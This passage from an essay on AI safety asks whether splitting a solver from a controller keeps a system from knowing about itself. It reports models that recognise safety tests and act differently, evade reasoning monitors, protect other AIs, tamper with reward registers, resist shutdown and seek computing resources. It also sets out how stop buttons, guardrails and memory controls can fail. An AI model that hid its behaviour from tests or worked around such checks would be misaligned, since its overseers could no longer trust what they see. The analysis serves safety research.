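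This count assumes that the receiver already knows the four possible messages and only has to find out which one the controller chose. But a solver may not know that messages exist. Suppose the solver is a language model that works on the roster in writing, and the controller inserts the same sentence halfway through every run: "You have worked on this long enough, so give your best roster." By the engineers' count, the sentence carries zero bits because it never varies. But the solver can infer from it that something is reading its work, can write in it, and penalizes length. If the solver had put the chance of supervision at 1 in 1,000 and now treats it as certain, it has gained about 10 bits on that question alone.

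A single sentence can also change behaviour a great deal. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of two of Anthropic's models in an environment that offered a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Including or omitting the line is a yes-or-no choice, so it carries at most one bit. With the line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative, and peralice picked this line because it had been the most telling change in earlier tests, so most sentences would probably have less effect. Still, the same bit affected the two models very differently, and counting bits could not have predicted that difference.

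Engineers can avoid this leak by having the controller change settings instead of sending sentences. The ward's controller can change a setting from 2 to 3 so that the solver rotates shifts among three nurses instead of swapping them between two. The solver has no rule for interpreting the change as the act of another program. Timing could still leak information, because if the search freezes whenever the controller reads the score, a solver with access to a clock could detect regular gaps. Byrnes worried about a similar leak in his oracle from a race condition, a fault that makes a program's result depend on which of two processes finishes first. Such a fault could carry information about the physical machine into the world-model.

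### Memory of earlier runs

A solver that remembers its runs can learn from halt orders. With 20 checkpoints, a run has 21 possible endings: the controller stops it at one of the checkpoints or never does. A record of when the run ended therefore holds up to 4.4 bits, and after 1,000 runs the solver could have up to 4,400 bits about when the controller stops a search. If searches keep ending soon after they stall, a capable solver could infer that something ends stalled searches and that it would get more time by spreading out its improvements.

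DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, warns that episodic memory may improve an agent's situational awareness. Episodic memory is memory of particular events one took part in. It differs from semantic memory, which holds facts, and procedural memory, which holds skills. For the roster solver, a log of which searches ended early would be episodic. An improved rule for choosing swaps would be procedural, and the solver could use the rule without any record of the runs that produced it.

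DeChant also argues that designers may find it easier to withhold an agent's memories from it than to withhold other information. Human memories depend on many regions of the brain and can change when a person recalls them, but engineers can decide where an artificial memory is stored and what may read it. DeChant proposes four principles:

- Users should be able to interpret the memories.
- Users should be able to add and delete them.
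- The format should let users detach the memories from the rest of the system.
- The agent should not be able to edit them.

Detachable memory would suit the ward. The hospital could store the log with the controller and give the solver only last month's roster as a starting point, without running times or halt orders. SOFAI's fast solver learns from a store that also records how long each route took, so its designers would first have to split that store. Memory is much harder to detach once engineers have retrained a solver on its own past runs, because what it learned is then spread through its weights.

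### Results that return as data

The solver's rosters also affect the ward, and the ward supplies the solver's next data. A nurse who disliked last month's roster may write on the preference form, "Please don't let the program give me four nights in a row again." If the solver can read free text, its data now include a mention of a roster program and one of its effects.

In the discussion under his oracle post, Byrnes divided this route into two requirements. The system needs a record of its own actions, such as having written a 0 into a certain register, and information about their consequences, such as programmers reading the register and then changing what they do. With both, it can learn how its decisions affect the world and start choosing them for their effects.

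A commenter had suggested that blocking the consequences, so that no feedback loop carried information about the system back to it, would be enough to keep it self-unaware. The commenter doubted that anyone could do this thoroughly, having worked for a company that sold insights about advertising. The company removed identifying details from customer data for export and met the legal standard, but later found that it could still narrow any customer's identity down to about three people.

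Byrnes agreed that blocking the consequences would be very difficult, and proposed blocking the record of actions instead. This would require hardware and software security, but no cleaning of the data. The reply was that a system without such a record could not learn or optimise, so it would just be ordinary software. Byrnes answered that it could still optimise in other ways, such as finding the most likely continuation of a web page. The only thing it could not do is choose an output because of what people would do after reading it.

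Another commenter accepted that a self-unaware oracle would be safe, but doubted that anyone knew how to build one or could tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware. This objection is weak against the roster search, because engineers can read its code and list every variable it uses, but it is strong against a trained network. Byrnes himself pointed out that researchers understand the procedure that trained GPT-2 far better than they understand GPT-2. A rule that keeps self-knowledge out of certain variables is of little use if nobody can find those variables in the weights.

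Some commenters also argued that a system's effects can shape it without any self-knowledge. Evolution gave bacteria ways of preserving themselves, although bacteria don't know they exist. Byrnes replied that a system may preserve itself only by chance, may do so more often after chance successes, or may plan to do so from the start. He placed the self-unaware oracle in the first case, bacteria in the second, and humans and dangerous AIs in the third. A reader objected that the oracle might not stay in the first case, since people keep some prediction projects running and shut others down. Projects whose biases happened to help them survive would become more common, even if no system ever detected the benefit.

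This could happen on the ward if engineers tried fifty versions of the solver and kept the one with the best final score. One version might happen to report its improvements late, so the controller would keep predicting more and let it search longer. The extra time would give it the best roster, and the engineers would keep it, although no version has any information about the controller. They could prevent this by subtracting a penalty for search time from each score, but they would have to notice the problem first.

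### Leaving self-knowledge out of the plan

Byrnes wanted to keep the record of actions out of the world-model. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, allows the record but restricts how the planner uses it. His agents store each situation, the action they took and the situation that followed. A learning program uses this record to build a predictor of the environment, which takes a situation and an action and forecasts the next situation.

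The same record shows what the agent did in each situation. A second learning program could use it to predict the agent's own choices, and Holtman counts such a predictor as a type of self-knowledge. An agent that learns from its own actions therefore always has the data for a self-model, but the designer decides whether to build the second predictor and whether the planner may use it. None of Holtman's designs uses such a predictor for planning.

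At every step, his agent uses the learned predictor to simulate a future, called the planning world. It finds the best action there and performs it in reality. Planning is counterfactual if the designer deliberately makes the planning world different from the real one. In one design, the real agent stops permanently if someone presses a stop button, a time limit passes, or the planning world predicts suspiciously high success, which could mean the agent has suddenly become more powerful. In the planning world, people can still press the button, but the agent carries on acting afterwards, so it gains nothing directly by preventing them from pressing it.

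The ward's roster search already works a little like this, because its simulated month contains nurses and shifts but no order to stop at noon. But Holtman's agent is self-aware by Byrnes's definition, since its planner treats some events as its own actions. The designer has left out only the fact that somebody can end those actions.

Holtman describes two ways for the excluded facts to matter again, one of which is through other people. An agent that aims to make paperclips might plan to threaten people until they help. If its model of people is accurate, it may predict that the threats work better once it has blocked access to the stop button. It would then have a reason to control the button even though the button has no effect on its simulated actions.

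The solver can also come to represent itself through the predictor of the environment. Holtman calls the part of the agent that computes its actions the compute core. The agent may observe this hardware directly or read its own design documents on the internet, and the planning world may then include the core as an ordinary object. Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the count to a register in the core, and the agent's reward depends on that register. The planner could then consider changing the register instead of making paperclips, and might wreck the core in the process. This can happen even if nobody builds a model of the agent's own choices.

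Holtman's defences against such tampering don't rely on ignorance. One is to cap the reward, so that tampering can gain at most some amount B, and to place alarm sensors around the core. If a detected break-in costs 200 × B and the agent expects to evade the sensors 99% of the time, the expected penalty is

0.01 × 200 × B = 2B

which is more than the most it could gain. If designers can read the planning world as a list of objects, they can also edit it, for example by adding a barrier around the core that does not exist in reality. They could presumably delete the core from the list by the same method, but an agent without that entry would face the anvil problem.

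Holtman also applies counterfactual planning to an oracle whose data may include its earlier answers and their effects. The oracle looks for the answer that would best predict the future in a planning world where nobody reads the answer. It therefore has no incentive to choose a self-fulfilling prophecy, even with such data.

These designs are easiest to build when the planner is separate from the learned world model, because the designer can then choose what to pass from one to the other. Holtman thinks other learning systems could also have the stop mechanism. But a language model that reasons in writing draws its plans and its knowledge from the same weights, so it has no separate planning world from which the designer could leave out a fact.

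### What a language model learned beforehand

A language model's pretraining text may include papers on stopping rules, news stories about AI companies, and accounts of how developers test their models. A solver built from such a model may therefore have a detailed third-person description of systems like itself. Berglund and colleagues' prompts told each model which chatbot to play, but a situationally aware solver would have to apply the description to its own circumstances without that help.

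The best public evidence that current models do this comes from safety tests. A model that recognises a test has connected its general knowledge about testing with the text it is reading. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 (Willison 2025, quoting the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks). The tests tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime. In all three scenarios, the model often wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the scenarios when it didn't say so, and no longer trusted the results to show how it would behave in real situations.

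Anthropic later reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model expressed such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal activity also largely distinguished tests from real use. At that point, Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour.

Anthropic reports that evaluation awareness influenced the choices of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, more often than those of its other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for interpreting the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated safety audits, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared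 with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The result also applies to Fable 5.2, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The percentage also doesn't show whether the model can tell tests from real use. Every audit is a test, so a model that mistook all its work for tests would still score highly. The finding about Sonnet 5's internal activity is better evidence on this because it compares tests with real use.

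OpenAI's models show a similar trend. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how graders will score or reward it. OpenAI warns readers to consider the evidence of evaluation awareness when interpreting the absence of failures in its alignment tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the GPT-6.2 Astra card, released two months later, showed more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume that future versions always recognise tests.

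Recognising a controller differs from recognising a test, but both involve inferring from text who produced it and why. A model that can identify an artificial blackmail scenario could probably also tell that a sudden request to conclude came from a supervising program. Even if engineers using such a model as the solver restrict the controller to halt orders, erase the solver's memory after every run and remove all mention of the solver from its data, the model will still have learned about AI systems in pretraining. This evidence concerns some of the most capable models available, but MetaCtrl's solvers were much smaller and may recognise far less.

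Developers could filter descriptions of AI out of the training text, but the advertising company's experience suggests that a capable model might reconstruct much of what they removed. Fine-tuning a model to stop mentioning its circumstances would not help, because Anthropic already expects models to recognise some tests without saying so. So if the ward needs a solver that knows nothing about itself, the conventional search program is a much better candidate than a language model told to think only about rosters.

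## What the separation buys for safety

A conventional search program can work without a self-model while a controller decides how long it runs, using a table of five numbers. According to premise 4 of the relocation argument, this separation makes the system no safer, because the danger comes from the system as a whole having a self-model. But some of the ways an AI system can be dangerous require much more self-knowledge than others.

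### How much self-knowledge each danger takes

Suppose a system behaves well only when people are testing it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of deception by language models, lists three abilities that strategic deception requires. The system must know its context, including whether it is being tested. It must choose actions for their expected consequences, and it must represent what people believe and how to influence them. Its knowledge of context must be first-person, as Berglund and colleagues' definition of situational awareness requires.

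*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers showed models a transcript and asked whether it came from a test. The models were good at distinguishing tests from ordinary conversations. But a model could do this just by classifying the text, as it might classify a letter as a complaint, so the result alone doesn't show that models apply the answer to themselves.

A system can also do well in tests but not elsewhere without planning to, and without a self-model of any grade. If engineers try every new roster solver on the same five wards and keep the one with the best scores, they may end up with a solver that suits those wards and does badly on others.

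To influence its own training deliberately, a system needs first-person knowledge. It has to know that training may follow and that the training will change the system itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes theoretical work on models that choose their answers to shape how training changes them, and at least one experiment that reported this behaviour. Freezing a solver removes the opportunity to influence training, whatever the solver knows.

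An AI may resist shutdown for two reasons, which *Existential Indifference* (2026) discusses in connection with deceptive AI. It may value its own continued operation, or a goal that it expects to achieve only if it keeps running. The paper proposes an AI with no interest in its own survival, which removes only the first reason. To address the second, the paper suggests limiting rewards to single episodes, so that goals don't carry over, and rewarding the AI for being replaceable.

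A system that acts on the second motive may need only a third-person description of itself. Suppose a program whose goal is good rosters can send messages. Its model of the hospital includes "the roster program" and a technician who plans to switch that program off. The program might ask her to wait, just as it would if she planned to unplug the printer, even if nothing in its model identifies the roster program as itself. Some AI systems already protect machines other than themselves. *AI Safety* (2026) mentions "peer preservation", in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs, and suggests that models may learn this behaviour by imitating human drives in their training text.

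A planner can seek materials without a self-model, since a goal of making paperclips is reason enough to seek wire. But the value of more computing time depends on how much the solver would achieve with it, so a planner that seeks computing time needs a model of the solver's performance.

A system can make harmful mistakes without self-knowledge, and lacking it can contribute to them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a system that ignores competing explanations of its data can make wrong and overconfident predictions, which increases the risk of harm. A system that can't tell its reliable answers from its guesses can't warn people when it is guessing.

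| Danger | Least self-knowledge needed to plan it | How it can arise without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Behaving well only when tested | First-person knowledge | Engineers keep the version that does best on a fixed set of tests |
| Influencing one's own training | First-person knowledge | Training reinforces whatever happened to raise the score |
| Resisting shutdown | Third-person description | Versions that happen to be hard to stop stay in use longer |
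| Acquiring computing time | Performance model | Versions that take more time or memory get better results |
| Giving harmful answers by mistake | Not applicable | Poor data, faulty reasoning or ignorance of one's own limits |

The lower grades can still contribute to the more serious dangers. *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes situational awareness from knowledge of one's own internal states, abilities and limits, but counts both among the abilities that make deception possible. It also repeats a suggestion by Binder and colleagues that identical models could coordinate without communicating, because each could use its self-knowledge to predict the others. Such coordination might require only a good process model and the information that the others are copies.

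### A controller that seeks resources

Acquiring computing time takes the least self-knowledge of the dangers that a system can plan, and it can be worked out in the theory's own terms. Suppose a controller expects to buy 1,000 computations from the solver at 0.01 each, for a total of 10. Its engineers have also given it the option of requesting cheaper computing. The request costs 1 and halves the price, so the total becomes

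1 + 1,000 × 0.005 = 6

Making the request gains 4, so a controller that follows the theory will make it. The gain may be larger, since some computations that weren't worth 0.01 may be worth 0.005.

If the controller can repeat the request, a second one saves 2.5 and a third saves 1.25, both more than the cost of 1. A fourth would save only 0.625, so the controller stops after three. A controller that serves twenty such wards and expects to buy 20,000 computations would make seven requests.

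This controller has a forecast from its solver model of how many computations will be worthwhile and a list of actions with their costs and effects, but no first-person knowledge. It can request cheaper computing without predicting anyone's reaction, because the engineers have already entered the request's effect. It would need such a prediction to ask the head nurse for a later deadline. The resource-seeking comes from the controller's objective and its permitted actions. If the cheaper computing comes from delaying the pharmacy's program, and that delay loses the hospital 6, the controller records a gain of 4 while the hospital is worse off by 2 overall.

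The relocation argument works well here. Moving the performance model from the solver to the controller leaves the incentive intact, because any module that can both forecast performance and make the request will predict a benefit from making it.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and argue that removing any one of the three greatly reduces the risk. This suggests remedies for the controller, which is not very intelligent but has a goal and an action that serves it. Engineers could remove that action from the controller's list, or add the pharmacy's loss to the cost of the request, which would raise the cost from 1 to 7 and make the request unprofitable.

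They could also use a myopic policy, which counts only the next computation. A request that costs 1 would then appear to save just 0.005, so the controller would never make it. But some searches would stop too early.

### Selection without self-knowledge

The resource-seeking controller at least calculates the benefit of its request. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* argued that a system can acquire resources without calculating the benefit. The commenter recalled a learning system that won a contest by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same machine ran out, even though it had no access to information about other programs.

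Byrnes answered with his earlier distinction between repeating actions that have succeeded by chance, as evolving bacteria do, and planning them from the start. He also distinguished events in the algorithm from events in the physical world. A brilliant chess move is physically just some transistors switching on and off. A pattern of memory operations that happened to transmit radio signals could have large physical effects, but within the chess algorithm it would be a meaningless series of steps. The program looks ahead only in chess, so it can't plan to transmit anything.

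AI safety researchers worry about disasters in which a program might overwrite its own reward, secure its power supply and then build more memory. Byrnes argued that such a sequence is astronomically unlikely to occur by chance, and that planning it requires a world-model and knowledge of how the program is connected to the world. He accepted that any system may come to repeat chance successes because of their physical effects, but thought this much easier to control. He noted that a camera company also practises selection when it copies the features its engineers like into its next model, and that nobody considers this especially dangerous.

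He then asked for an example of a global catastrophe caused by a system that does not plan through the physical world. The commenter imagined a program that only tries to fill memory with zeros. It happens to find a security flaw that lets it write to other memory, then a way to get zeros back from other computers by flooding them with traffic, and eventually ever stronger radio signals that kill all life on Earth. The commenter admitted that the story requires a lot of luck, but replied that evolution had been lucky too.

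Reaching a result that needs several steps takes much less luck if each step improves the score by itself. Suppose there are five steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt. A program that must take all five in one attempt will succeed about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If it can keep each success and continue from there, it needs about 5,000 attempts on average. Selection is therefore most dangerous where small steps towards a harmful result already improve the score and the system gets many attempts. It has far less opportunity to produce such a result when engineers compare fifty versions of a roster solver than when a training run makes millions of updates.

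Byrnes's answer is convincing for schemes that bring no benefit until they are complete, since these take foresight. But his original claim that self-preservation is "completely out of the question" for a self-unaware system is too strong. A system that doesn't know about itself can't plan to preserve itself, but people may still select systems that happen to behave in self-preserving ways.

Another commenter thought the real issue was whether the system chooses actions for their predicted consequences. Storing the sentence "I am running on this specific computer" in a program's memory would not make the program an agent, while a program that chose its output for its effects would be one even without the sentence. Byrnes found this reasonable, but still hoped that keeping self-knowledge out would be easier to verify.

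### What changes when the model moves

Premise 4 is right that a delay by the composite system of its own shutdown would have the same effect on the ward wherever the system stored the shutdown time. But the probability of a delay may depend on where that time is stored. Suppose the controller stores the server's shutdown time, noon, but can only stop the search or let it continue. The solver can compare millions of plans, but its plans contain only nurses and shifts. No process in the system has both the shutdown time and the ability to plan around it. If engineers merge the two modules into one large network with access to email, a single process may have both.

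This protection depends on keeping the information from the solver, which is difficult if the solver is a language model. If engineers can do it, the solver, though capable, lacks the knowledge it would need to plan some of the worst harms in the table.

The controller's model can also be much narrower than the self-knowledge that worried Byrnes. The roster profile, for example, has no entry for the server or the staff. Harder tasks may require a broader model. A controller that divides a month of computing among research projects might have to forecast which results people will need, when they will review them and which projects they are likely to cancel. It would then have a third-person description of the organisation that runs it, and probably of itself.

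A narrow task also allows the controller to be weak. In Sahoo and colleagues' framework, a system can't form or maintain a deceptive strategy without sufficient reasoning ability, which a table of five numbers certainly lacks. Weak controllers can still be useful, as Cao and colleagues' small classifier was, but they are easier to mislead, even by accident.

Suppose the ward's controller uses a simple rule and stops as soon as the last second of search gained less than 0.06, the penalty for a second of delay. The solver checks each improvement before reporting it, and the checks fall behind, so the reported scores rise more evenly than the true ones:

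| Seconds | True quality | Reported quality | Last reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.08 |

With prompt reports, the controller would stop after four seconds, when quality minus the cost of time is 0.61. With delayed reports, it lets the search run into a sixth second. If the roster has stopped improving by then, that value is only 0.51. The solver is not built to favor longer searches, and the controller's rule is sensible given accurate scores, but together they use more time than they should. Testing each module separately might not reveal the problem.

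Engineers can also inspect, freeze or replace a separate controller. They can check every figure in a performance profile, but they can't read the 4 billion parameters of MetaCtrl's controller in the same way. A frozen controller can't learn to request more resources, but it also can't adapt when the solver changes. Replacing the controller doesn't change any self-model the solver may have.

The separation has another drawback for safety if it makes the solver less able to detect its own errors. This matters little for the ward, because a controller with records of past searches can often predict failure as well as the solver could. It would matter more for a solver that contained information about which facts it had guessed but could not report it.

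### Prediction without a stake in the outcome

Scientist AI, a current proposal for a highly capable but safe system, keeps the idea of separation but largely gives up on ignorance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central module, the Predictor, which receives a question and some context and returns a probability. The Predictor should approximate the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a broad set of initial assumptions and a fixed body of data.

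Two features of the Predictor's training should prevent it from developing goals. First, the data distinguish facts from statements. If a nurse writes that the night shift is understaffed, the data record only that she wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. Likewise, when people express goals in the training text, the Predictor should treat their words as evidence about those people, not as something to imitate.

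The other feature is "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Even choosing between two versions by how accurate their forecasts proved in use would break this rule, since a version can improve its record by influencing events. Developers may add later events to the data, but only for a new training run.

The Predictor can have extensive information about its own effects. Its answers may change the events it forecasts, so Bengio and colleagues include its published answers as variables in the model. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that the training questions always specify the Predictor's answer in advance, by asking how probable an event would be *if* the Predictor gave that answer. This Predictor would probably count as self-aware by Byrnes's original definition, because its model singles out the consequences of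 its own outputs. Its safety depends on something closer to his later idea of within-universe processing, in which a program never chooses a step for its effects on the world.

*AI Safety* describes a separate program, called the scaffold, that receives any goal the system needs to pursue, develops a plan and proposes actions. A guardrail then uses the Predictor to estimate how much an action would increase the risk of a harm that the designers have specified, and blocks the action if the estimated increase is too large.

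The guardrail measures this increase in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the scaffold proposes the request for cheaper computing, and the designers have listed a late delivery of medicines as a harm. If the Predictor puts the probability of a late delivery at 1% without the request and 3% with it, the increase is

ln(0.03 / 0.97) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 1.12

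With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block the request. It would not do so if nobody had thought to list late deliveries.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the risk of the specified harm above an agreed limit. Under their assumptions, they prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group randomly initialised Predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any of these groups. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

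Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users would take 100 wrongly approved messages for each user. If only 1% of Predictors made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. One misconception, such as a belief that flattery is harmless, could cause thousands of the errors, so the true share might be far larger. They argue that misconceptions that fit a particular harm so well would also be rare, and that nothing in training would directly favour them.

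The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends mainly on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. A search for dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that R is small if it found many, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or the safety of scaffolds that act as agents.

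Leaving out such scaffolds raises the relocation argument again, this time about goals instead of the self-model. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the wider proposal, argues that the design moves goal-directedness across a boundary into the scaffold. Enforcing that boundary is then a matter of governance, because nothing in the Predictor prevents people from connecting it to an agent. According to Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who interviewed him, Bengio now believes the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics reply that the approach would be less technically solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter.

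The move is still worthwhile if the scaffold is code that people can read. A goal in a few hundred lines of code is much easier to find and change than one that training has spread through a network's weights. This advantage shrinks if the scaffold becomes a large learned model.

### The case for better metacognition

Keeping self-knowledge out of AI systems could also make them less safe. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems need better metacognition, the monitoring and control of their own thinking. It focuses mainly on problems that calculation alone can't solve, perhaps because the situation is new or people's values conflict. A system may have several rules of thumb for such a problem and still need to decide which to trust.

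They describe three metacognitive tasks: finding the information a strategy requires, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking whether the result is plausible. One example is a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. To do this, she needs some knowledge of her own limits. Language models, by contrast, often output an invented answer when "I don't know" would be correct.

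Johnson and colleagues think the main safety risk for now is that systems people rely on simply fail. A system with well-calibrated confidence could concentrate on the most likely risks, "appropriate self-models" would help it anticipate failures, and continual monitoring would help it recognise dangerous moments. Suppose 10 of every 100 rosters break a rule about rest periods. If a self-model flags 20 rosters for a person to check, including 8 of the faulty ones, only 2 faulty rosters reach the ward unchecked.

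This benefit doesn't require the solver to have the self-model. Johnson and colleagues suggest separate controllers that choose between strategies and auditors that criticise results, as well as checks built into the model. Knowing which rosters tend to be faulty also requires only a performance model, with no information about servers or shutdowns. On this point, their view is compatible with that of Bengio, who co-authored both papers. The Predictor, too, should recognise its own uncertainty and leave the scaffold to decide whether to act or abstain.

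Other parts of their proposal are harder to reconcile with a self-ignorant system. They want AI systems to balance people's interests, adapt to the social context and reason wisely about themselves, for example when deciding whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. To do this well, a system would probably have to know who made the request, what it could do and what the consequences would be, which is close to situational awareness. A separate controller with these abilities would no longer be weak or narrow.

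Their evidence that such abilities would make AI safer comes mainly from people. People who reason wisely tend to cooperate more and care more about the common good, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that wise AI might too. They acknowledge that AI wisdom could be very different from human wisdom, and they list possible misuse as an open question. But they argue that trying to build wise AI would add risk only compared with halting all AI progress, not compared with making systems more capable while neglecting their metacognition. This supports giving systems knowledge of their own limits more clearly than knowledge of their own position. *AI Deception* counts both as ingredients of deception, but only knowledge of limits is needed to catch most mistakes.

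### When separation helps

The ward's original installation has most of the benefits of separation and few of the drawbacks. Its controller needs only a performance profile, because it can only stop the search, let it continue or change a setting. The solver is a conventional program with no other source of information about its position. Neither module could plan to resist shutdown or to behave well only in tests, but merging them into one capable network could make both possible.

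If the hospital replaces the search program with a large language model, the separate controller can still save time and flag likely errors. But it offers little protection against a solver that can already tell when it is being tested.

If the controller can buy computing power, the incentive to acquire resources returns, however little the solver knows. Separation then helps only if the engineers limit what the controller can request or penalize it for the losses it causes elsewhere. They should apply the same penalties when they compare versions of the whole system. Otherwise, they may select a version that takes too many resources, even though no module planned to.

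If the controller also has to negotiate deadlines and predict what the staff will do, it needs much of the self-knowledge that the engineers kept out of the solver. The engineers would then have to examine the controller as carefully as they would a solver with that self-knowledge. They may still prefer this arrangement if the controller is the smaller module and they can test it separately, but they can no longer assume that it lacks self-knowledge.
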